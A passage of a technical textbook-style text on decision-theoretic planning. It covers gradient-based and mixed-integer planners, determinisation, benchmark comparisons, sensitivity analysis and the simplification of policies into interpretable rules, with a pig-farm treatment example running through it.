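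JaxPlan represents each yes-or-no action as t = σ(wθ), where θ can be any number, and repeatedly moves θ in the direction that raises the total reward. Suppose w = 1 and θ starts at 0, so t = 0.5. For an ill pig in month 2, the derivative with respect to θ is 180 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 45. A step of 0.01 times the derivative moves θ to 0.45 and t to 0.61. For a healthy pig, the same step lowers t to 0.48. When time runs out, JaxPlan rounds every value above 0.5 to "treat" and the rest to "leave".

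A limit on the number of actions requires a correction after each step. If the vet can treat only one pig and the soft treatments are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, JaxPlan subtracts 0.2 from all three. This brings the second largest down to 0.5, so only the first pig rounds to "treat".

The choice of sharpness, w, is a compromise between smoothness and fidelity to the exact problem. Aroosh and Taitler (2026), in *Model-Driven Policy Optimization in Differentiable Simulators via Stochastic Exploration*, plotted the total reward for two power generators at several values of w. With a large w, the surface kept the cliffs and plateaus of the exact problem, and the derivative gives no useful direction on a plateau. A small w made the surface smooth, but its highest point could be a poor or even infeasible choice in the exact problem.

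### GurobiPlan

GurobiPlan keeps the logic exact. Its unknowns are the actions in the window, unlike the integer programs of the previous section, whose unknowns are the rows of a policy. To represent a > b, it adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

δ = 1 implies a − b ≥ ε

δ = 0 implies a − b ≤ 0

where ε is a small positive number. Other rules handle "not", "if" and rounding in a similar way, and Gurobi approximates curved functions with straight segments.

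The solver also needs limits on every variable, and tight limits shorten its search. GurobiPlan finds them by interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each formula from the ranges of its inputs. A pig's health lies between 0 and 1, so its price lies between 300 and 1,000. Multiplying by the yes-or-no condition for the month of sale widens the range to between 0 and 1,000, and subtracting the cost of any injection gives a monthly reward between −100 and 1,000.

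A mixed-integer program has no random draws, so GurobiPlan replaces each random quantity with its mean. Bernoulli(0.5) becomes 0.5. The alternative is to put many sampled futures into one program, which would soon become too large to solve. Using the mean introduces no error if everything that follows is linear. For example, when the farmer treats an ill pig in month 2, its health next month becomes 0.5 and its price 650, which is the correct expected price.

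### What the mean of a test leaves out

The same replacement makes the vet's test useless. In month 1 the pig is ill with probability 0.1, so the mean test result is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. This number is the same for every pig, so the program can't base treatment on a positive or negative result. By month 2 the risk of illness is 0.27, above the treatment threshold of 1/7, so the plan is to treat every pig. If only the test were averaged and the pig's health stayed random, the result would be 0.8 for every ill pig and 0.1 for every healthy one. The test would then distinguish ill pigs from healthy ones perfectly, which overstates its accuracy.

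Replanning fixes this as long as the results arrive regardless of the plan. Suppose the vet offers only the month 2 test and charges 5 kroner for it. The test raises the expected utility from 754.4 to 764.4, so the farmer should buy it. GurobiPlan's model includes the test's cost but no benefit from it, so the program never orders the test and never gets a result it could use to improve the plan.

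JaxPlan samples outcomes, but its fixed plans share this weakness because a fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to a result. JaxPlan can also train a neural network that chooses each action from the current state. When health is hidden, that network would need the test results or a belief about health as its input.

### Problems that defeat replanning

Removing the randomness from a model before solving it is called determinisation. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that determinised each problem, passed it to a fast planner called FF, and replanned whenever something unexpected happened. Determinisation became popular because this program won the first probabilistic planning competition in 2004, against programs that reasoned about the probabilities.

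The winning version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. On the pig farm, the most likely pig starts healthy and stays healthy, so the plan would be never to treat, which is worth 727.7 kroner. A later version turned each outcome into a separate action that the planner could choose. Yoon and colleagues ran it on the 2006 competition's problems, where it had the highest success rate in five of the nine domains and never ranked below second.

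Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, argued that this approach fails on some problems, which they called "probabilistically interesting". A blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), summarizes their conditions. The problem must have more than one route to the goal, and the choice of action must affect which route the decision maker follows. It must also have a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. At some point, two actions that could both still lead to the goal must carry different risks of ending in a dead end.

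In one example, a climber is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Passers-by will certainly put it back if the climber calls for help. Climbing down alone is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. If the model keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, it leaves out the fall, and climbing down alone looks best. If the model treats every outcome as a separate action, the planner picks the one where the climber gets down safely. In both cases, replanning cannot help after a fall. Giving each outcome a cost of −log(probability) solves this example, because climbing down safely then has a cost of 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, but this method fails on many other problems.

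The pig farm has no dead end, since an ill pig can recover. Even when a problem has dead ends, other methods may not do better than replanning. In the 2004 competition's exploding-blocks problem, where a wrong move can destroy a block for good, the later version of FF-Replan was the only program with any successes.

Researchers have since tried to keep the speed of determinisation while accounting for some of the risk it ignores. One program samples several complete futures, solves each as a deterministic problem and averages the results. The average is still too optimistic, because each solution uses knowledge of its own future. This method would value the oil wildcatter's later drilling decision at 55 instead of 20, because it swaps a sum and a maximum.

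*Probabilistic Planning with Reduced Models* (Pineda and Zilberstein, 2019) divides each action's outcomes into primary ones, which can happen any number of times, and exceptions, which can happen at most k times in a plan. The original FF-Replan has one primary outcome per action and k = 0. With k = 1, the climber's fall stays in the model with its true probability of 0.4, so the solver can take it into account. Pineda and Zilberstein found that either allowing more primary outcomes or allowing a few exceptions could improve on determinisation.

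### A comparison on 155 problems

Gimelfarb and colleagues tested JaxPlan and GurobiPlan on 19 domains from the planning competitions. Twelve domains, from 2011 and 2014, had only discrete variables and ten instances each. The other seven, from 2023, had both discrete and continuous variables and five instances each.

On the discrete problems, they compared the two programs with PROST, which won both of those competitions. PROST builds a tree of actions and simulated outcomes, and runs more simulations of the actions that have done well so far. On the mixed problems, they used DiSProD, the 2023 winner. DiSProD also follows derivatives, but calculates an approximate distribution over future states instead of drawing samples.

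Scores are averages with five seconds per decision. A score of 0 means the program did no better than acting at random or doing nothing, whichever is better, and 1 means it matched the best result of any program. Some rows combine two competitions' versions of a domain.

| Discrete domain | GurobiPlan | JaxPlan | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic advising | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Cooperative recon | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
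| Crossing traffic | 0.61 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Elevators | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.97 |
| Game of life | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Navigation | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| SysAdmin | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Triangle tireworld | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| Wildfire | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.64 |

PROST performed best overall. GurobiPlan did well on academic advising, where a student must work back from a desired course to its prerequisites. GurobiPlan did poorly on navigation, whose designers included dead ends to defeat determinisation. JaxPlan was strongest on wildfire, where many events happen independently and a short-sighted response often works.

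JaxPlan also struggled with dead ends, although it does not replace outcomes with their means. Gimelfarb and colleagues suggest that its samples may miss a rare sequence of events. If a plan has a 2% chance of disaster, for example, 30 sampled futures will all look safe 55% of the time.

| Mixed domain | GurobiPlan | JaxPlan | DiSProD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating and ventilation | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
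| Mars rover | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Mountain car | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Power generation | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Race car | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reservoir | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Drone flight | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

On the mixed problems, JaxPlan won most often at every problem size and time budget, but its lead over DiSProD was often small, with five of the seven scores differing by 0.05 or less. GurobiPlan matched the best score on the reservoirs, whose rules are nearly linear, but made almost no progress on most of the other problems. Nonlinear functions add many variables to its program, and some goals lie beyond the planning window it can handle.

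Instance size changed the ranking slightly on the discrete problems. GurobiPlan won most often on the smallest instances with three or five seconds, and JaxPlan won most often on the second-largest with five. Extra time helped GurobiPlan most. Between one second and five, its average over the nine discrete rows rose from 0.57 to 0.68, while PROST's rose from 0.80 to 0.86 and JaxPlan's from 0.50 to 0.53.

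The comparison somewhat favours the new programs. Gimelfarb and colleagues tuned both separately on every instance, for up to ten hours when the time limit was five seconds per decision. PROST and DiSProD ran with their competition settings, adjusted only for the time limit. JaxPlan's narrow lead over DiSProD is therefore less convincing, while PROST's lead is more convincing because PROST achieved it without such tuning.

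Replanning seems to matter a good deal. In the 2023 competition, JaxPlan ran without it, using either one fixed plan or a trained network, and lost to DiSProD.

### JaxPlan since 2024

JaxPlan has changed considerably since that comparison. According to pyRDDLGym's guide to version 3, almost all of RDDL's probability distributions now have usable derivatives, and each kind of soft operation has its own sharpness. Since version 2, JaxPlan has also run a second search in parallel that needs no derivatives of the model. This search tries random variations of the plan's parameters and shifts towards those that score well, so it can make progress where the soft model is poor.

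On the package page for version 3.1, pyRDDLGym's developers warn that JaxPlan can perform poorly on some discrete problems and recommend trying PROST. The guide suggests comparing scores in the soft and exact models during the search. If only the soft model's score keeps improving, the program is solving the wrong problem. The soft model also leaves out termination conditions, so a plan's score may include rewards from after the real run would have ended.

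GurobiPlan's main limitation has not changed. pyRDDLGym's guide still describes the planner as replacing random variables with their means, and recommends a shorter planning window when the solver is slow.

Aroosh and Taitler tried to get gradient search off the plateaus by adding random noise to the actions during training. Their method first simulates a run without noise and measures how strongly the total reward depends on the action at each step. It then simulates another run with more noise at the steps that matter most, and uses this run to update the policy. It beat JaxPlan on each of six instances from the 2023 competition. With 11 generators, for example, it averaged a profit of 16,890, while JaxPlan averaged a loss of 54,034.

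These experiments show that gradient search can cause a poor result even when the model is accurate. They trained small neural networks instead of replanning, so they don't show how much noise would help JaxPlan when it replans, which is the mode that did well in 2024.

### One policy for every instance

Replanning repeats its work at every step and for every new instance. *Vejde* instead trains a single neural network for a whole RDDL domain. The network receives the state as a list of true facts, such as "p1 is ill". It links each fact to the objects involved and passes numerical summaries back and forth along these links. It then chooses a type of action and an object to apply it to. The same weights serve every object, so a network trained on farms with three pigs could also run on a farm with eight.

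The network was trained on five of each domain's ten instances and tested on the other five, for each of five random splits. When it learned by copying PROST's actions, its average score on new instances differed by only 0.01 from its score on the training instances, but was 0.26 below PROST's. The table shows its results on new instances when it learned by trial and error instead, alongside those of ordinary networks each trained on a single instance.

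| Domain | Vejde | Separate network per instance | PROST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill teaching | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Academic advising | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| SysAdmin | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Traffic | 0.61 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Tamarisk | 0.56 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Crossing traffic | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Elevators | 0.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

On average, Vejde scored 0.05 higher than the separate networks, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual differences were large in both directions, so the average doesn't show that one shared network is generally as good as many specialised ones. The elevator result suggests a problem with training, because the same kind of network scored 0.87 there when it was trained to copy PROST. The network can therefore represent a good policy, but training by trial and error didn't find one.

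PROST scored higher, but running it for 100 episodes on every instance took about two days, whereas the trained networks took minutes. PROST also needs an accurate simulator whenever it makes a decision, while Vejde needs one only during training. A shared policy is therefore most attractive when many similar cases must be solved quickly.

Vejde would not suit the pig farm as it stands. It chooses each action from the current facts alone, so it would need a memory variable or a belief to use the results of earlier tests. The experiments also excluded problems with hidden states.

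## Checking the policy and turning it into rules people can follow

A solver can return a policy and an expected utility that look reasonable even when the model contains a mistake. Before anyone acts on the policy, the modeller should simulate it, compare it with simpler rules, check it for strange choices and find out which numbers it depends on. A policy that passes these tests may still be too long for a person to use, so the modeller may also have to shorten it.

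### Simulation and simple baselines

To simulate a policy, a program draws a pig's health and test results from the model's probabilities, follows the policy and records the profit. It repeats this for many pigs and averages the profits. On the two-decision farm, the best strategy is to treat no pigs in month 1 and to treat a pig in month 2 if either of its tests was positive. The average profit from simulating this strategy should approach the solver's figure of 765.47 kroner.

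Individual profits under this strategy range from 200 to 1,000 kroner, with a standard deviation of about 324. The average profit from 1,000 simulated pigs will therefore usually fall within 20 kroner of the true value, and the average from 100,000 within 2 kroner. A larger gap between the simulated average and the solver's value suggests an error in the solver, the compiled model or the simulator. Close agreement shows that the calculation matches the model, but not that the model's probabilities are right, because the simulator and the solver use the same ones.

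A baseline is a simple rule to compare with the best strategy. Never treating earns 727.70 kroner, nearly 38 less than the best strategy. Treating every pig in month 2, whatever the tests show, earns 754.40. Most of the improvement therefore comes from using the drug at the right time, and the tests add only 11.07 kroner.

Such a small difference is hard to see in a simulation. With separate random draws for each strategy, the program needs about 6,000 pigs per strategy before the difference is twice its standard error. If it runs both strategies on the same pigs with the same random numbers, about 1,000 are enough.

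### Reading the policy

A long policy table is easier to read without the rows for situations that can never occur under the strategy. The farmer's table for month 2 has eight rows, but four are for pigs he treated in month 1, and the best strategy never treats then. In larger models these rows make up most of the table. Luque, Arias and Díez (2017), in *Synthesis of Strategies in Influence Diagrams*, warn that huge tables make it hard to find errors in a model and to convince experts that its advice is reasonable. Their software turned the strategy for a lung cancer model, whose largest table had more than 15,000 columns, into a tree with five leaves.

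In the remaining rows, the modeller can look for counterintuitive choices, such as less treatment for a sicker patient. In *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021) found that the optimal policy for an individual patient sometimes recommended more aggressive treatment in a healthier state than in a sicker one.

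A strange choice may come from an error, but it may also be correct. Suppose the pig drug prevented illness without curing it and cost 50 kroner. Treating a healthy pig would gain 20 kroner on average, and treating an ill one would lose 50, so the farmer should treat the pigs that test negative. The modeller should therefore trace a strange choice back to the numbers behind it before deciding the model is wrong.

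### What the tests are worth

The value of information is how much an observation raises the best expected utility. Without tests, the farmer's best strategy is to treat every pig in month 2, which has an expected utility of 754.40 kroner per pig. With both tests, the best strategy has an expected utility of 765.47 kroner. The two tests together are therefore worth 11.07 kroner per pig, which is the most the farmer should pay for them.

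The second test alone is worth 9.99 kroner. The first test alone is worth nothing, because the farmer would treat every pig in month 2 whatever the result. But it adds 1.08 kroner once he has the second test, so the value of one observation can depend on which others are available. If each test cost 5 kroner, buying both for every pig would gain 1.07 kroner over buying neither, while buying only the second would gain 4.99.

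Seeing each pig's true health in both months would be worth only about 13 kroner more than the existing tests. This value of perfect information is the most that more accurate tests in those months could add.

To find the value of knowing a variable before a decision, the modeller can solve a large model's diagram again with an extra information arc. *Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2008) instead reuses a compiled circuit, entering each value of the variable in turn. In the paper's example, a woman can buy a weather report before deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her best strategy, which is to buy the report and follow it, is worth $52.50 to her. Knowing the weather for certain before her first decision would be worth another $21.30.

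### How far the numbers can change

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes the model's numbers to see whether the best strategy changes. Suppose an injection costs c kroner instead of 100, and let b be the probability that the pig is ill in month 2. The two options are then worth

leave: 860 − 490b

treat: 930 − 280b − c

so the farmer should treat when

b > (c − 70)/210

If the cost is below 70 kroner, he should treat every pig in month 2, even one that is certainly healthy. If it is above 280, he should treat no pig, even one that is certainly ill. At 100 kroner the threshold is 1/7, as before.

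The tests never make the farmer completely certain, so his choices change within a narrower range. If he left the pig alone in month 1, the four possible pairs of results give beliefs of 0.06, 0.20, 0.69 and 0.90. Putting these into the formula gives the costs at which the best rule changes:

| Cost of an injection (kroner) | Best rule for month 2 |
|---|---|
| 68 to 82 | Treat every pig |
| 82 to 112 | Treat if either test was positive |
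| 112 to 215 | Treat if the second test was positive |
| 215 to 259 | Treat only if both tests were positive |
| Above 259 | Never treat |

In every case in this table, the farmer should leave all pigs untreated in month 1. Below about 68 kroner, he should also treat pigs that test positive in month 1.

The current strategy therefore stays optimal for costs between 82 and 112 kroner. By the same method, it stays optimal for an initial risk of illness between about 0.06 and 0.43. The model uses 0.1 for this risk, and the strategy is much less sensitive to it than to the cost.

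Such a range shows when the best strategy changes, but not how much the change matters. If the cost rose to 120 kroner and the farmer kept his old rule, he would wrongly treat the 9% of pigs that test positive and then negative, losing 8 kroner on each, or 0.72 kroner per pig across the herd. A modeller should report this loss along with the range.

### Sensitivity in larger models

The simplest method for a large model is to change a number and solve again. To find the value at which the strategy changes, the modeller can repeatedly halve the interval that contains it. Solving the model ten times narrows the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. Repeating this for hundreds of numbers takes a lot of computation.

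A decision circuit allows a quicker first check, because one downward sweep gives the derivatives for every number in the model. Bhattacharjya and Shachter use derivatives to find, at each decision point in the circuit, the range over which a number can vary while the chosen option stays best. If the number moves outside the range for any point the strategy can reach, the strategy is no longer optimal. If it stays inside the ranges for all points, including those the strategy never reaches, the strategy is still optimal. The method gives no answer when the number moves outside the range only for points the strategy never reaches.

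In the umbrella example, the probability of sunshine is 0.6. The quick method guarantees that the strategy is optimal for probabilities from 0.44 to 0.67 and rules it out below 0.44 or above 0.89. The exact range in which it is optimal is 0.44 to 0.84. Bhattacharjya and Shachter suggest using the quick method to find the numbers that might matter and solving the model again only for those.

Models that repeat over time have a further complication, because the same number appears in every time slice. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (Charitos and van der Gaag 2012, originally from 2006) studied a model of pneumonia in intensive-care patients on ventilators, with 30 variables for each day. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of pneumonia is below a lower threshold, treats immediately if it is above an upper one, and orders more tests if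 it lies between them.

When the same number affects several days, the probability of pneumonia can fall and then rise as that number increases, so the decision can change more than once. For one patient, the model recommended withholding treatment when the chance that a patient on certain drugs has a low temperature without having pneumonia was set to 0.2. That recommendation held for values between 0.09 and 0.43. For values below 0.09 or between 0.43 and 0.88, the model recommended more tests, and above 0.88 it recommended immediate treatment. Checking only the two ends of a plausible range could miss such changes.

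Other decisions were more sensitive to the model's assumptions. One patient had a 0.134 probability of pneumonia, just above the lower threshold of 0.12, so the recommendation was to do more tests. This assumed that 70% of patients with pneumonia have a raised white blood cell count. If the true figure were below 67.6%, the recommendation would change to withholding treatment. For a third patient, whose probability of pneumonia was 0.98, the decision to treat stayed the same even after large changes in the assumed accuracy of the chest X-ray findings.

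The decision maker's attitude to risk can matter as much as the probabilities. The 2010 paper *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (Bhattacharjya and Shachter, 2012) gives the example of an owner who can test an oil field before deciding whether to drill. If she is indifferent to risk, she should drill without testing. If she is moderately risk-averse, she should test, then drill only if the result is positive. If she is five times as risk-averse as that, she should do neither.

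These studies show that some of a model's recommendations can be robust while others are fragile, so the modeller has to check each important decision separately. But the studies are worked examples and do not show how often fragile recommendations occur in practice.

### Growing a tree of questions

So far, "compiling" has meant translating a diagram into a form that a computer can solve. Some researchers also use it to mean turning the solved diagram into a short procedure that a person can follow. One such procedure is a situation-action tree, a set of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action.

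Lehner and Sadigh (2013), in *Two Procedures for Compiling Influence Diagrams*, a paper from 1993, wanted procedures for teams that make urgent decisions, such as identifying an object from sensor readings. Their algorithm grows a tree one question at a time:

1. Start with the action that is best without any information.
2. For each end point of the tree and each question not yet asked on the way there, calculate how much the answer would raise expected utility. Multiply this by the probability of reaching that end point.
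3. Add the question with the largest result, and put the best action after each possible answer.
4. Repeat until the tree is long enough or further questions add too little.

On the pig farm, the tree for month 2 grows as follows:

| Question added | Gain | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (treat every pig) | – | 754.40 |
| Is this month's test positive? | 9.99 | 764.39 |
| If not, was last month's test positive? | 1.08 | 765.47 |

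The finished tree has two questions and three end points. The farmer treats the pig if this month's test is positive, or if it is negative but last month's was positive, and otherwise does not treat it. The tree is exactly as good as the full table. Each question has a default action, the best choice given what the farmer knew before asking it, so he can stop early if he runs out of time.

The algorithm adds the single question with the largest gain at each step, but this does not guarantee the best tree of a given size. For example, a summary reading may be the most useful single question but add nothing once the user knows the two detailed readings behind it. The algorithm then puts the summary first, although the best two-question tree would leave it out.

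It can also stop too soon. Suppose a machine needs repair exactly when two indicators disagree, and each is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the other. Neither indicator alone changes the probability of a fault, so each has a gain of zero, but together they show whether the machine needs repair. The pig farm has a mild form of this problem, since the first test has no value until the farmer has asked about the second.

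Lehner and Sadigh therefore give a second version that looks several questions ahead and adds the group with the highest average gain per question. They expect few problems to require looking more than two questions ahead. Looking further ahead takes more computation, and only an exhaustive search guarantees the best tree.

They report no experiments with either version and leave open how large a nearly optimal tree must be. The five-leaf tree for lung cancer is encouraging, but it is a single case, and a different method produced it. Their algorithm also assumes that the value of each piece of information stays the same over time. For a problem with several decisions, the modeller needs a separate tree for each decision or a structure that carries information forward.

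### Stored rules or fresh computation

A program or a person can look up a stored rule or calculate the best action for each new case. The pig farmer's calculation is short. If he left the pig alone in month 1, the odds that it is ill in month 2, before counting either test result, are 0.27/0.73, or about 0.37. He multiplies these odds by 3.04 if the first test was positive or 0.75 if it was negative, and then by 8 or 0.22 for the second test. He treats the pig if the final odds are above 1/6. The tree gives the same answers without arithmetic.

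Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz (2013), in *The Compilation of Decision Models*, a paper from 1989, compare the two approaches by their net value over the life of a system:

net value = r × (expected utility per case − cost of delay per case) − cost of memory

where r converts the value of one case into the value of all future cases. Fresh computation uses all the evidence but takes longer, which can be costly if the patient is having a heart attack. Stored rules are faster but usually leave out some of the evidence. A full table for n yes-or-no findings has 2ⁿ entries, so each extra finding doubles the memory it needs.

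Heckerman and colleagues estimated how many findings such a table should include, assuming a single yes-or-no decision and findings that are independent once the true condition is known. When several findings were strong evidence, a table with about 16 findings lost less than 1% of the expected value. When most findings were weak, the table needed about 50 to keep the loss to 1%.

A table with 16 findings has 65,536 entries, which a computer can store easily but which is useless as a printed guide. With 50 findings, it has about 10¹⁵. Stored rules are therefore most useful when a few strong findings settle most cases and decisions must be made quickly, while computing each decision afresh is better when many weak findings have to be combined. The estimates come from invented patterns of evidence, and Heckerman and colleagues planned to study real ones.

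Stored rules also go out of date. If the price of an injection rises above 112 kroner, the farmer's tree is no longer the best one. He can use the ranges from the sensitivity analysis to see when to replace it.

### Policy graphs

Using a tree for one decision may require information about events from months ago, so someone has to keep records. In a policy graph, which is a drawing of a finite-state controller, the current node replaces these records, so the user only has to remember that node. Van Gerven and Díez drew their policy for carcinoid tumours in this form.

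On the pig farm, the farmer can use a chalk mark as the memory. He leaves every pig alone in month 1 and marks the pen of any pig that tests positive. In month 2, he treats every marked pig, and treats an unmarked one only if its new test is positive. This graph gives the full 765.47 kroner. Marked pigs don't need a second test, so the farmer could skip 17% of those tests, which would save money if the vet charged for them.

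A graph can also show how much memory a problem needs. Hansen and colleagues solved the ten-move maze problem and reduced the best strategy to a graph with 58 nodes. The robot almost always needs only its latest observation. It must also use earlier observations when it detects a wall only to the west, because this happens in two cells, one next to the goal and the other next to a dead end. Hansen and colleagues can shrink a graph further by merging nearly equivalent parts, with a limit on the expected utility this loses.

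### The cost of a simpler rule

Garcia and colleagues call the loss from using a simpler policy the "price of interpretability". It is the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the best policy of the simple kind. On the pig farm, the losses are small:

| Rule | Expected utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Treat in month 2 if either test was positive | 765.47 | 0 |
| Treat in month 2 if that month's test is positive | 764.39 | 1.08 |
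| Treat in either month if that month's test is positive | 761.45 | 4.02 |
| Treat every pig in month 2 | 754.40 | 11.07 |

The modeller can choose the form of the rule first and then find the best rule of that form. Garcia and colleagues do this with monotone policies, which never give a sicker patient less treatment than a healthier one. With ten levels of health and three levels of treatment, there are 59,049 possible policies but only 66 monotone ones. When patients or treatments have no natural order, the modeller can group them into classes and order only the classes. For larger problems, Garcia and colleagues add the restriction to a mixed-integer program.

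They tested these policies in a model of ten years of blood-pressure treatment for 66.5 million Americans. The simple policies came close to the optimum and did better than clinical guidelines, saving more than 3,246 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 patients, or about 12 days per patient. The small loss from simplicity is good evidence that the complicated policy is unnecessary in this model. The advantage over the guidelines is less certain, because the policies were optimized for the same model used to evaluate them.

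A simple rule also has to compromise between states, so the best one depends on how common each state is among the patients a clinic starts with. A rule designed for one clinic may therefore be a poor choice for another. The best unrestricted policy for an MDP is the same whatever the starting mix, because it can treat each state separately.

The modeller should also let the other decisions adjust before measuring the loss from a rule. In the oil-field example, the best strategy is worth $5.21 million to the owner. If she always drills, she has no reason to pay for the test. Always drilling without the test is worth $3.17 million, so the rule costs her $2.04 million. Keeping the test would lower the value to −$16.83 million and greatly overstate the loss from the rule.

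All these figures assume that people follow each rule perfectly. The pig farmer's two-test rule is worth 1.08 kroner more than the rule that uses only the current test. Missing an injection for a pig whose current test is positive costs about 127 kroner on average. If the more complicated rule caused him to miss one in 34 of these injections, its advantage would disappear.
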